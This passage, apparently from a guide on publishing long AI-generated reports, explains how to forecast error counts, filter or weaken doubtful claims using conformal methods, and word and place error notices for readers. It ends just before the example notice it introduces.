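The publisher's own reports are a better test. Before anyone checks a report, the publisher writes down a range that should contain its error count with, say, 90% probability. Checkers then go through the claims and count the errors. After many reports, the publisher calculates the *coverage*, which is the share of reports whose count fell inside the range. Over 100 reports, sound 90% ranges should contain the count about 84 to 96 times. Over 20 reports the test is much weaker, and even 16 hits would give little reason to doubt the ranges.

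The average number of errors can match the forecast even when most reports fall outside the forecast range. Suppose the publisher forecasts three to ten errors for each of 100 reports by the system that writes two kinds of report. The reports will average six errors, as forecast, but about 60 will fall below the range, about 35 above it, and only five or six inside. When many counts fall on both sides of the range like this, errors are clustering or the publisher has missed a difference between subjects. If the counts all fall above the range, the confidences are too high.

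A quicker check is to compare the variance of the error counts with their average. If reports are of similar length and errors are independent, the two are about equal. For the system with two kinds of report, the variance is about nine times the average. The number of error-free reports is equally informative. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that two or more of ten reports as long as the ferry report contain no errors is about one in 4,000. For the system with two kinds of report, four or five error-free reports out of ten would be normal.

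Checking ten reports in full takes 3,000 judgments. With the same number of judgments, the publisher could instead check 60 random claims from each of 50 reports, and forecast the number of errors in each sample. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, about 15 of the 50 samples should contain no errors. If there are two kinds of report with different error rates, about 29 should. Sampling covers more subjects, so it is probably better for a publisher with varied reports. With either method, the publisher has to correct the error counts for the verifier's false alarms, which could otherwise make a good forecast look very inaccurate.

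A publisher could also cheat on a coverage test by giving a range so wide that it always contains the count, such as zero to 300 errors. So the ranges have to be narrow as well as reliable, and "Training and scoring models on the warnings they give" covers scores that reward both.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed an earlier version of this idea in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*. They noticed that a single confidence for a long answer is ambiguous, because "80%" could mean an 80% chance that the answer is completely correct, or certainty that 80% of it is correct. They replaced it with a probability distribution over levels of correctness. For example, a model might put 70% on "fully correct" and 30% on "mostly correct".

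Huang and colleagues adapted the asking and sampling methods to produce these distributions. The model either graded its own answer repeatedly, usually from 0 to 5, or wrote several more answers to compare with the original. They used the share of times each grade or degree of similarity occurred as its probability. To test the result, they calculated the expected calibration error for each level of correctness and averaged these errors, giving more weight to more common levels.

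They tested five models, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, on three sets of questions and one set of news articles to summarise. Neither method was more accurate on all four. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, comparing answers had an average error of 18% and self-grading 29%. On the news summaries, comparing answers had an error of 65% and self-grading 15%. The models are long out of date, but this reversal is still a reason to test a forecasting method on the kind of report it will be used for.

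Their scale would need changes for long reports. GPT-4 graded most of the answers for overall quality, so a grade of 4 out of 5 doesn't mean that four-fifths of the claims are true. Six grades are also too few. Converting factual precision to a grade from 0 to 5 and rounding it would give a 5 to both a ferry report with one error and a report with 29. Bands of error counts, such as none, one to five, six to 15 and more than 15, would work better. The weighting would also need to change, because the worst reports may be in a band that contains only one report in 20, which has little effect on the average.

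Like claim confidences, forecasts for whole reports can be well calibrated without distinguishing good from bad. For the system that writes two kinds of report, a publisher could give every report a 60% chance of almost no errors and a 40% chance of about 15, and be perfectly calibrated over many reports. Huang and colleagues therefore measured the correlation between expected and actual grades as well. A publisher can do the same with error counts. Their best method reached a correlation of 0.47 on ASQA but only 0.19 on the news summaries. An identical forecast for every report has no correlation with the actual counts, so to do better the publisher needs information that differs between reports, such as their subjects, sources and claim confidences.

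## Removing or weakening doubtful claims before delivery

A publisher that expects about six errors in a report can try to remove them instead of warning readers about them. It ranks the claims by confidence and deletes the least certain ones until the remaining claims are probably all true. The shorter report then needs no warning. This can work well for a ten-claim answer, but it removes nearly everything from a 300-claim report.

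### Twenty-one claims out of 300

The 200 best-supported claims in the ferry report each have a 99.5% chance of being true. If errors are independent, the chance that 21 such claims are all true is 0.995²¹, or 90.0%, and with 22 claims it drops to 89.6%. So a publisher that wants at least a 90% chance that every remaining claim is true can keep only 21 of the 300 claims. About 273 of the 279 claims it deletes would be true.

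The limit is almost the same without the assumption of independence. Adding up the doubts, as Adams's bound does, guarantees at least a 90% chance that all 20 claims are true, however the errors are correlated. If errors cluster, the publisher might safely keep many more than 21 claims, but it would have to know a lot about the clusters to rely on that.

A publisher that accepts a few errors can keep many more claims. The table shows how many can stay if the publisher deletes the weakest first and wants at least a 90% chance of staying within its error limit, again assuming that errors are independent.

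| False claims the publisher accepts | Claims that can stay |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| At most one | 106 |
| At most two | 203 |
| At most three | 225 |
| At most ten | 300 |

Allowing up to three errors instead of none keeps 204 more claims. But a publisher that does this ought to tell its readers, so it still needs a notice.

### Finding the cut-off

These calculations need accurate confidences, and a publisher can rarely tell 99.5% from 99%. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to filter without them. Their method, *conformal factuality*, adapts conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past cases with known answers to limit the error rate on new ones. It works like this:

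1. Collect texts that the system wrote for past requests, split them into claims, and give every claim a score.
2. Have people check which claims are false.
3. In each text, note the score of the highest-scoring false claim. Deleting everything up to that score would leave only true claims.
4. Sort these scores from lowest to highest. With *n* texts and a tolerated failure rate of α, take the score in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. This is the cut-off.
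5. In each new text, delete every claim that scores at or below the cut-off, and join the rest into prose.

Suppose a publisher has checked nine texts, and the highest-scoring false claims in them have scores of 0.41, 0.55, 0.58, 0.63, 0.70, 0.74, 0.81, 0.88 and 0.96. For an 80% guarantee, the cut-off is the eighth score (10 × 0.8 = 8), which is 0.88. For 90%, it is the ninth, 0.96. For 95%, the position is 9.5, which rounds up to 10, but there is no tenth score, so the publisher can only meet the guarantee by deleting every claim.

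The proof is short. If the new text resembles the nine old ones, its own highest-scoring false claim is equally likely to take any of ten places in the ranking. Eight times in ten it falls below the eighth old score, and the program deletes it along with every other false claim in the text. In general,

1 − α ≤ probability that every kept claim is true ≤ 1 − α + 1 ÷ (n + 1),

where the upper limit also requires that no two texts have the same score in step 3.

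The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, which means that the new request could just as well have been one of the requests used for calibration. A publisher that calibrates on reports about shipping has no guarantee for reports about medicine. The guarantee is also an average over requests, so it can hold even if the method fails often on hard subjects and rarely on easy ones. Errors within a text don't have to be independent, because each text counts as one case. The scores don't have to be calibrated either, though bad scores make the filter delete more.

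Long reports raise the method's cut-off. Each text contributes the score of its most convincing false claim, and that score is usually higher in a text with more false claims. Long reports also make calibration more work. A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 checked texts, which means 5,700 judgments for reports like the ferry report.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested much shorter texts by GPT-4, 50 from each of three sources. They did the checking themselves because they had found many mistakes in crowd-workers' labels. About a quarter of the biographies were entirely correct before filtering, and removing around half of the claims raised that share to about 80%. On questions that people had typed into Google, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of correct answers by 15 percentage points, from more than 75%. In one case, GPT-4 had listed four people called John Estes, and the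 filter left only the blues guitarist.

When a publisher calibrates on only 25 texts, the share of correct outputs depends on which texts it happens to use. Mohri and Hashimoto redrew the calibration texts many times and found that this share varied with a standard deviation of about nine points. A publisher that calibrates once could easily get 70% correct outputs when it asked for 80%.

They also describe a weaker target, which guarantees that at least a chosen share of the kept claims is true. It brought only small gains in their tests, perhaps because 95% of a dozen claims is effectively all of them. It seems a more sensible target for a report with hundreds of claims.

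### Guarantees for particular kinds of request

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, addressed both the uneven guarantee and the heavy deletion. On short biographies by GPT-3.5, a single cut-off gave uneven results for people with popular and obscure Wikipedia pages. Their version lets the cut-off depend on features of the request, such as its topic, so that the guarantee holds within each group. It therefore keeps fewer claims about obscure people, about whom the model makes more mistakes.

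The simpler of two ways to delete fewer claims was to use a better scoring method. For medical questions with a 90% target, a combination of four scores, weighted to keep as many claims as possible, retained 39% of claims on average. The common method of counting how often a claim recurs in other answers retained 24%.

The other way is for the publisher to decide to keep about 70% of the claims, then work out the probability it can honestly state that the remaining text has no unsupported claims. The first method fixes that probability and accepts whatever text survives. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, the filter deleted nearly the whole answer at a fixed 90%, but nearly all of it could stay at 63%. Across the medical questions, the stated probabilities ran from 50% to 85% and matched how often the filtered answers had no unsupported claim. However, the checker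 was GPT-3.5, which compared claims with reference answers that a model had sometimes written, so a claim counted as supported may still be false.

A statement such as "there is a 63% chance that everything here is true" already gives readers a calibrated notice about the whole document. Cherian and colleagues allowed up to three false claims in biographies, where their scores were less reliable for detecting errors, and aimed to keep 80% of the text. That target suits long reports much better than requiring every claim to be true.

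Groups can overlap, since a person can be both a politician and a woman born before 1900. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (Liu and Wu, 2024) tested ordinary conformal filtering on biographies of 8,541 people in 77 overlapping groups. The method came close to its target over everyone, but missed it within groups by up to ten percentage points on average. One remedy starts with a common cut-off, finds the group with the worst error (allowing for its size), resets the cut-off for that group using only its own examples, and repeats. This and a regression method reduced the errors within groups, though less than similar corrections did for the confidences of single claims.

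For a publisher of market reports, the groups might be industries, countries or kinds of source. The publisher has to choose the groups in advance and have enough checked reports in each. Few publishers will have enough for a subject as narrow as Baltic ferries.

### Claims that depend on other claims

Deleting a doubtful claim can remove the support for another claim. For example, the ferry report's total of 31 ships is the sum of fleets of nine, twelve and ten. If the filter removes the "twelve", the total still remains, and it is probably wrong if the "twelve" was wrong.

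*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) requires each kept claim to follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and the claims kept before it. A model graphs which claims depend on which. The filter then removes any claim that depends on a removed claim, and the calibration applies to the remaining claims as a whole. On competition mathematics problems, 90% of the filtered solutions met this standard, and close to 80% of the claims were kept. Ordinary conformal filtering, which assesses each claim separately, fell short of the target for this standard.

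A filtered solution can also serve as a draft. At a 95% target, when the researchers gave the filtered solution back to the model and asked it to fill in the gaps, the error rate fell from 28% to 10%. With drafts from the ordinary filter, it fell only to 26%. The difference was smaller at lower targets, but the result still suggests that a publisher with time should send a report back for repair after cutting it, and then check the repairs.

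*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that the method assumes knowledge of the true dependencies, which may not be available. This objection is a little too strong, because the lower limit of the guarantee holds even if the dependency graph is bad. But the graph does affect how much text survives, and GPT-4o had trouble drawing one for long solutions with many steps. Its graphs for biographies were nonsense and sometimes contained cycles, since facts like a person's birthplace and profession don't follow from each other. A market report contains both claims that depend on others and independent facts, so it probably makes sense to draw graphs only for its totals, comparisons and conclusions, and to treat facts like founding dates separately.

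### Filtering text based on searches

A system that searches before it writes can score claims against the pages it found. Conformal-RAG, which Naihe Feng and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this for *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), where a model answers from retrieved documents. The score of a claim *c* in answer to question *x* is

R(c) = max(0, the highest value of sim(x, d) × sim(c, d) over all retrieved pages *d*),

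where "sim" measures how alike two texts are in meaning. A claim scores well if some page is close to both the question and the claim. In their abstract, which *PreScience* (2026) reprints, Feng and colleagues report keeping up to 60% more good claims than direct uses of conformal prediction did. The score has an obvious weakness for reports, though. A page about the company's fleet is probably about as similar to "runs eleven ships" as to "runs nine ships".

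Later tests of the same score were less encouraging. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied it to systems that search up to three times, using the results of each search to plan the next. At a 95% target, filtering raised the share of responses with no unsupported claims from between 56% and 76% to between 96% and 97%. But it kept only 4% to 31% of the claims and left between about half and nine-tenths of the responses empty, and these empty responses counted as free of errors.

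Rehman and Yeh (2026) repeated the exercise in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* with an agent that decides when to stop searching. The table gives their results for GPT-6 Luna on three sets of 60 questions.

| Questions | Target | Answers with anything left | Claims kept | Non-empty answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (needs several pages) | No filter | 100% | 100% | 81% |
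| | 90% | 80% | 62% | 89% |
| | 95% | 36% | 24% | 95% |
| Natural Questions (Google queries) | No filter | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| | 90% | 51% | 36% | 85% |
| | 95% | 17% | 11% | 89% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | No filter | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| | 90% | 74% | 70% | 89% |
| | 95% | 51% | 43% | 96% |

On the Google queries with a 95% target, about 98% of all outputs counted as error-free, because 83% of them were empty. Of the outputs that contained an answer, 89% were fully supported. The guarantee still holds, but readers care about the answers they get, so a publisher that quoted the 95% figure to them would mislead them.

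The small samples made the filter stricter than necessary. With 30 calibration questions, the 95% cut-off is the score of the highest-scoring unsupported claim in the set, so a single confident mistake determines how much the filter removes. A larger set would allow a less extreme cut-off. GPT-6 Luna also judged its own claims, so the support rates may be too high.

### Empty answers and broken guarantees

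Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested the whole approach on biographies, mathematics and Google queries. They assumed perfect retrieval, so each model had enough reference material to answer the question. At high factuality targets, the filter still left many answers empty or too thin to be useful. Because an ordinary factuality score rewards empty answers, they propose reporting how many outputs contain anything and how many still contain enough correct information to answer the question.

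When they calibrated the filter on claims by GPT-4 and then applied it to text by a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the share of error-free outputs could fall below the guaranteed level, most clearly in mathematics. The share also dropped sharply when they replaced some of the true claims in biographies with plausible false ones. Adding the same proportion of false claims to the calibration set restored the guarantee, but left many more answers empty.

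Planting false claims is a severe test, but the first failure could happen to any publisher. Developers replace their models every few months, and each replacement changes which mistakes get high scores. A cut-off calibrated on last spring's model has no guarantee for this autumn's. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found a similar weakness in a different guarantee, about finding the passages that support or contradict a claim. When the claims differed from those in the calibration set, coverage fell short by up to 12.7 points. Recalibrating by group closed much of the gap for supporting passages.

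In one comparison, small models trained to judge whether one text follows from another scored claims at least as well as large language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation. Larger scoring models weren't reliably better than small ones. A publisher should therefore be able to score every claim in a long report and recalibrate the filter whenever the writing model changes.

### Making a claim vaguer

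Deleting a doubtful claim also removes any part of it that is reliable. A writer who isn't sure that a company runs nine ships may still be sure that it runs several. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, built a filter that tries to weaken doubtful claims before deleting them. For each claim below a confidence threshold, the model writes progressively less specific versions and rates its confidence in each. The program keeps the most specific version that meets the threshold, and deletes the claim only if none does. The model then rewrites the remaining claims as prose.

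To compare this with deletion, they needed a measure of how much information a claim carries. If E is the number of things of the relevant kind, and E꜀ is the number of which the claim would be true, they use

information = 1 − log(E꜀) ÷ log(E).

The database Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 for information, and "born in England" scores 0.28. Weakening "born in London" to "born in England" keeps about 70% of the information, while deleting the claim keeps none.

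They then compared error rates at equal amounts of retained information, averaged over a range of thresholds. Across five models, rewriting doubtful claims lowered this average more than deleting them did, leaving it 21% lower on biographies and 13% lower on LongFact questions. For GPT-5.2, the difference on biographies was 36%. Letting the model revise each doubtful claim freely, without a ranked series of versions, worked almost as well. Asking it to revise the whole text at once generally worked much worse, so most of the benefit seems to come from revising claim by claim.

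Telling a model to make its claims less specific until they are true isn't reliable either. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025), giving Llama 3 8B this instruction didn't produce the required accuracy. Models trained on examples of rewritten claims adjusted better to the accuracy target, becoming more accurate when it was higher.

The two approaches might change the 20 weakest ferry claims, each 85% likely to be true, as follows. The 97% likelihood for the rewritten versions is an assumption.

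| Treatment of the 20 claims | Expected errors in the report | Chance of no errors | True claims lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them | 6.4 | 0.1% | 0 |
| Make them vaguer, at 97% each | 4.0 | 1.7% | 0, but 20 say less |
| Delete them | 3.4 | 3.2% | 17 |

Weakening doubtful claims removes most of the errors that deleting them would remove, and it still gives the reader some information on each point. But it doesn't fix a claim whose basic premise is false. For example, if a company only operates terminals, changing "runs nine ships" to "runs several ships" leaves the claim false.

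Hedging a claim, as in "the company probably runs nine ships", keeps the figure and shows that it is doubtful. A vague version, such as "the company runs several ships", does neither. Hedging is better when the reader needs the figure, because they can then check it. If the figure doesn't matter, the vague version is better, since a page full of "probably" is tiring to read. Vague rewrites also need some disclosure. Goren and colleagues warn that rewriting a claim doesn't verify it, and recommend telling readers in high-stakes settings where the system has weakened the text.

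### When to filter, and what to tell the reader afterwards

Filtering out doubtful claims works better than a notice about likely errors when the text is short. If each of ten claims has a 99.5% chance of being true, all ten will be true about 95% of the time, and a warning about the other 5% would mostly be a distraction. Filtering is also better for claims that could do harm by themselves, such as a drug dose, because a reader who looks up one dose may never see a notice on the front page. A developer can also train the model to leave weak claims out from the start (see "Training and scoring models on the warnings they give").

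In a long report, filtering is worth doing if the verifier is good at finding errors. Deleting the 20 ferry claims that the verifier marked as doubtful would remove five of the six expected errors, but also 15 true claims. Removing those errors is worth losing the true claims, but the report would still have only about a one-in-three chance of containing no errors.

Deleting doubtful claims can also distort a report, even if every remaining claim is true. Suppose 28 of 40 ferry companies raised their fares. Companies announce increases but seldom announce that nothing has changed, so the evidence for the other 12 is thinner. If the filter removes six of those 12, readers will see increases at 28 of 34 companies, or 82% instead of 70%. Checking the remaining claims one by one won't reveal the problem. If claims are used in a count or comparison, marking the doubtful ones is safer than deleting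 them.

So a filtered report needs a notice that covers both the removed claims and the remaining errors. For the ferry report, the publisher could state that it removed 20 claims it couldn't confirm, list their topics, and add that about one of the other 280 is probably false. It should have a person check a random sample of the 280 before printing that figure.

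## Wording and placing the notice: what readers do with it

A publisher that removes doubtful claims from a long report usually still has to warn readers about the errors that remain. An accurate warning can do harm if it leads readers to doubt everything or to trust every unmarked claim. Researchers have tested warnings on news headlines and short AI answers. Their results help with the wording, though a forty-page report is very different from a headline.

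### General warnings

In 2017 Facebook put tips for spotting false news at the top of its users' feeds. Clayton, Blair and colleagues tested a similar warning on 2,994 Americans the same year (*Real Solutions for Fake News?*, 2021). Most rated the accuracy of nine political headlines, six of them false, on a scale from 1 to 4. Some read the warning first, some saw a "Disputed" or "Rated false" tag under four of the false headlines, and some got both. The table compares their ratings with those of people who got neither.

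| | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| "Disputed" tags | −0.24 | no clear change |
| "Rated false" tags | −0.34 | no clear change |

All these effects are modest. The general warning lowered ratings by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the "Rated false" tag lowered them by a little under four-tenths. The share of people who judged a false headline accurate fell from 29% to 19% with the "Disputed" tag and to 16% with "Rated false". But the general warning lowered belief in true headlines at least as much as in false ones, so it made people more suspicious without making them better at telling the two apart.

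When people also saw "Rated false" tags, the general warning had almost no effect on belief in true headlines, perhaps because the tags showed them which headlines to doubt. The pattern was weaker with "Disputed" tags, so the test needs repeating, but the result favours combining a notice with marks.

A standing disclaimer worked somewhat better with AI advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. After each answer, they saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answer. The advice on the logic questions was wrong about half the time. One group's advice ended with a reminder to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". Another group saw the less probable words highlighted in red or pink, and a third got the reasoning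 without the answer. The table covers logic questions where a person's first answer differed from the advice.

| Advice | Followed good advice | Rejected bad advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

The ratio compares how often people followed good advice with how often they followed bad advice, so 1 means they couldn't tell the difference. Only the disclaimer raised it significantly (p = 0.04). This is weak evidence, because Bo and colleagues made twelve such comparisons across the two tasks, and one result at that level could easily be chance. In the bean task, no version clearly improved the ratio. Participants saw the disclaimer only four times, in about ten minutes, and Bo and colleagues expect the effect to fade as users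 get used to it.

General warnings have become rare in AI-generated medical answers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, searched AI responses to 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images for disclaimers. The share of responses with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025 for language models, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 for models that read images. These figures don't show that patients came to harm, and readers would soon have stopped noticing a disclaimer on every answer. Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers that adapt to the clinical context of each answer, which seems a better aim than restoring the old ones.

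### What readers infer from a missing mark

Marking one claim also affects how people read unmarked claims. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false headlines. For one group, half of the false headlines had a "Disputed" tag. People rated accuracy on a scale from 0 ("not at all accurate") to 1 ("very accurate"). False headlines averaged 0.220 in the group without tags. In the group with tags, the tagged headlines averaged lower, at 0.187, but the untagged false headlines averaged slightly higher, at 0.229. About a fifth of the people who answered a question about the untagged headlines thought that fact-checkers had verified them.

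The effect was larger in a second experiment, which used a red "FALSE" stamp instead of the tag and had 1,568 people decide which headlines they would consider sharing.

| False headlines | Would consider sharing |
|---|---|
| No stamps on any headline | 29.8% |
| Stamped "FALSE" | 16.1% |
| Unstamped, while others had the stamp | 36.2% |

The people in this experiment had good reason to trust unstamped headlines more when others were stamped. In the group that saw stamps, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true, compared with 16 of 32 in the group without stamps. The four false headlines without a stamp therefore seemed more credible too.

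The same reasoning applies to the ferry report. Before the publisher marks any claims, a reader should give each one a 97.9% chance of being true. Once the publisher marks the 20 weakest, the chance for each of the other 280 rises to 98.8%. Readers can reasonably trust the unmarked claims a little more, as long as they don't treat them as certain. A reader who takes five unmarked claims still has about a 6% chance of getting at least one that is false.

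Pennycook and colleagues found that they could remedy this by also stamping "TRUE" on most of the true headlines. People were then slightly less willing to share the unstamped headlines than if there had been no stamps, since a missing stamp now clearly meant that nobody had checked. A publisher whose specialist has checked 60 claims could mark those too. That would put 80 marks in the report instead of 20, so it may be better to state how many unmarked claims are probably wrong, though none of these experiments tested that wording.

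Automatic verifiers make the problem worse because they can fail to flag claims they cannot judge. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people checked data-based articles with an AI checker. Fifteen let the checker find doubtful claims first, then added their own. The checker was accurate on simple claims that data could settle. But it returned "unverifiable" only once in 79 claims, and never for the claim the researchers had chosen because nobody could verify it. Someone who relied on the checker to find doubtful claims would probably have missed that one.

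### "I'm not sure, but"

A publisher can also mark a claim with words. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 404 people, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up. Most also saw answers from an AI search engine, which were wrong on four of the eight questions. For one group, half of the AI answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". For another group, the hedge was impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but". The researchers added hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

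First-person hedges reduced people's agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised their accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. People who saw no AI answers were the most accurate, at 74.2%, which is unsurprising because half of the AI's answers were wrong.

A further breakdown shows where the improvement came from. Each figure is the share of people's own answers that were correct.

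| What people saw | AI answer right | AI answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI answers, with no hedges in the group | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, no hedge on this answer | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, hedged answer | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, no hedge on this answer | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answer | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Hedges made people more accurate when the AI was wrong and less accurate when it was right. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, their accuracy rose overall. But 17 of the 20 marked claims in the ferry report are probably true. If readers reacted to them as people did here, a first-person hedge would lower their accuracy on those claims by about one percentage point, and an impersonal one by about eight. These figures are rough because the breakdown was exploratory. A mark on a claim that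 is 85% likely to be true should prompt readers to check the claim rather than reject it.

The evidence for writing in the first person is weaker than the main result suggests. The two kinds of hedge differed significantly on only one measure, people's willingness to use the system, and the first-person hedge did worse on it. It still seems right for a publisher to write "we expect errors", because that makes clear who is responsible. When Kim and colleagues asked participants why the AI had expressed uncertainty, most thought it had trouble with the question, but a few suspected it was avoiding responsibility. A vague notice probably raises that suspicion more than a specific one does.

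Small changes of wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
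| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |

Few writers would expect a 28-point gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty certain". If a publisher let a model choose its own hedge for each of the 20 ferry claims, readers would get 20 different signals about equally doubtful claims. "I'm not sure" would be especially misleading, because these claims are usually true and people almost never relied on an answer that began that way.

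Length also affects trust. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had 301 people estimate the chance that AI answers were correct. The models' own confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones about 75% to 78% of the time. The estimates of people who read the models' ordinary explanations did so only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Longer explanations made people more confident, but no better at telling right from wrong. If the same holds for reports, readers will trust forty pages of detail more than the detail justifies, and the notice has to counter that.

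Steyvers and colleagues also examined cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, with "I'm not sure" for low confidence and "I'm sure" for high. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers selected the cases afterwards, so nobody read a full set of matched answers. On the multiple-choice questions, the matched wording also didn't help people choose better answers, since most of them lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a right one. Readers of a report will often be in the same position, so a mark is much more useful if it leads them to the evidence.

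### Percentages and calibrated words

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether publishers lose readers' trust by stating uncertainty. In four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website, readers saw facts on subjects such as immigration, with uncertainty expressed in words or as a numerical range. People noticed the uncertainty, but numerical ranges reduced trust only slightly. Trust fell mainly when the uncertainty was stated in words. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, got a similar result with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people. A range may have made the number seem slightly less trustworthy, but it didn't affect trust in the source.

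Averages can hide disagreement between readers. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies of environmental risk estimates in which 25% to 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite. In small focus groups on breast cancer screening, a graph with a confidence interval confused women with less education and lowered their trust in the information. A publisher with a general readership should therefore put the plain number first and keep any range short.

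Two large organisations have tried to fix the meaning of words instead. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives its authors a table of terms with a range of probabilities for each. The US intelligence agencies have a similar table in *Intelligence Community Directive 203*, or ICD 203, their standard for written analysis, which dates in its present form from 2015. The main terms compare like this:

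| IPCC term | Probability | ICD 203 term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

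The same word can mean different things in the two tables. A ferry claim at 85% confidence is "very likely" for an intelligence analyst but only "likely" for a climate scientist. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, unlike those in ICD 203, so anything "virtually certain" is also "likely".

Both organisations separate how probable something is from how good the evidence is. IPCC authors rate their confidence in a finding from "very low" to "very high", based on how strong the evidence is and how far it agrees. ICD 203 tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. It also asks them to explain why they are uncertain and, where appropriate, what would change that uncertainty.

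Readers don't reliably learn these private meanings. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), David Budescu and colleagues asked people in 24 countries, in 17 languages, what IPCC sentences meant. On average, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence gave the numerical range as well as the word.

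Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested the ICD 203 terms on 924 people in *Verbal probabilities: Very likely to be somewhat more confusing than numbers* (2019). Without numbers, people's interpretations matched the standard 32% of the time. When the range followed the term in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)", they matched 66% of the time. Putting the numbers in a pop-up label or a separate table one click away did not substantially improve people's interpretations. A publisher that explains its marks only in a key on page two should expect many readers to miss the explanation.

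Calibrated words also fail to distinguish between the ferry report's most confident claims. Its 200 strongest claims have 99.5% confidence, above the top of the ICD 203 scale, and the next 80 have 97%. "Almost certain" suits both groups in ordinary English, yet a claim in the weaker group is six times as likely to be false. Counts express the difference better, because readers can easily understand that about one of the 200 claims is wrong and about two of the 80.

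### From single answers to long reports

None of these experiments gave people a long report with a notice on the front. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) comes closer. It surveyed 63 people about an AI system that helps to write literature reviews. On average, they rated their trust in its summaries and reports without extra human checking at 3.02 out of 5, and researchers were not detectably more cautious than others. People who expected the system to save them more time also tended to trust it more. But the survey measured self-reported trust and didn't test any warnings.

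Six of Clayton's nine headlines and half of Pennycook's were false, and about half of the AI answers in the studies by Kim and Bo were wrong. When so much is wrong, making readers more suspicious often helps. But the ferry report has 49 true claims for every false one, so if a warning makes readers doubt all the claims equally, nearly all the claims they doubt will be true.

Publishers of long reports may also be tempted to write a long notice, since they have the room. Prajod (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, gave 40 people news articles with no disclosure of AI use, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Trust fell only with the detailed version. Readers checked sources more often with either disclosure, and most often with the detailed one. The sample was small, and the disclosures concerned the use of AI, not the number of errors. Still, a short notice with a fuller account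 at the back seems sensible.

A link beside a marked claim should open the relevant passage in the source rather than an explanation written by a language model. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave some people the full source text, some retrieved passages and some model-written explanations to help them judge data that an AI tool had extracted from documents. The explanations made checking fast, but people who had them were less likely to detect errors.

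### A notice for the ferry report

The following notice fits the forecast from "Forecasting the number of errors in the whole report" and could go at the top of the first page:

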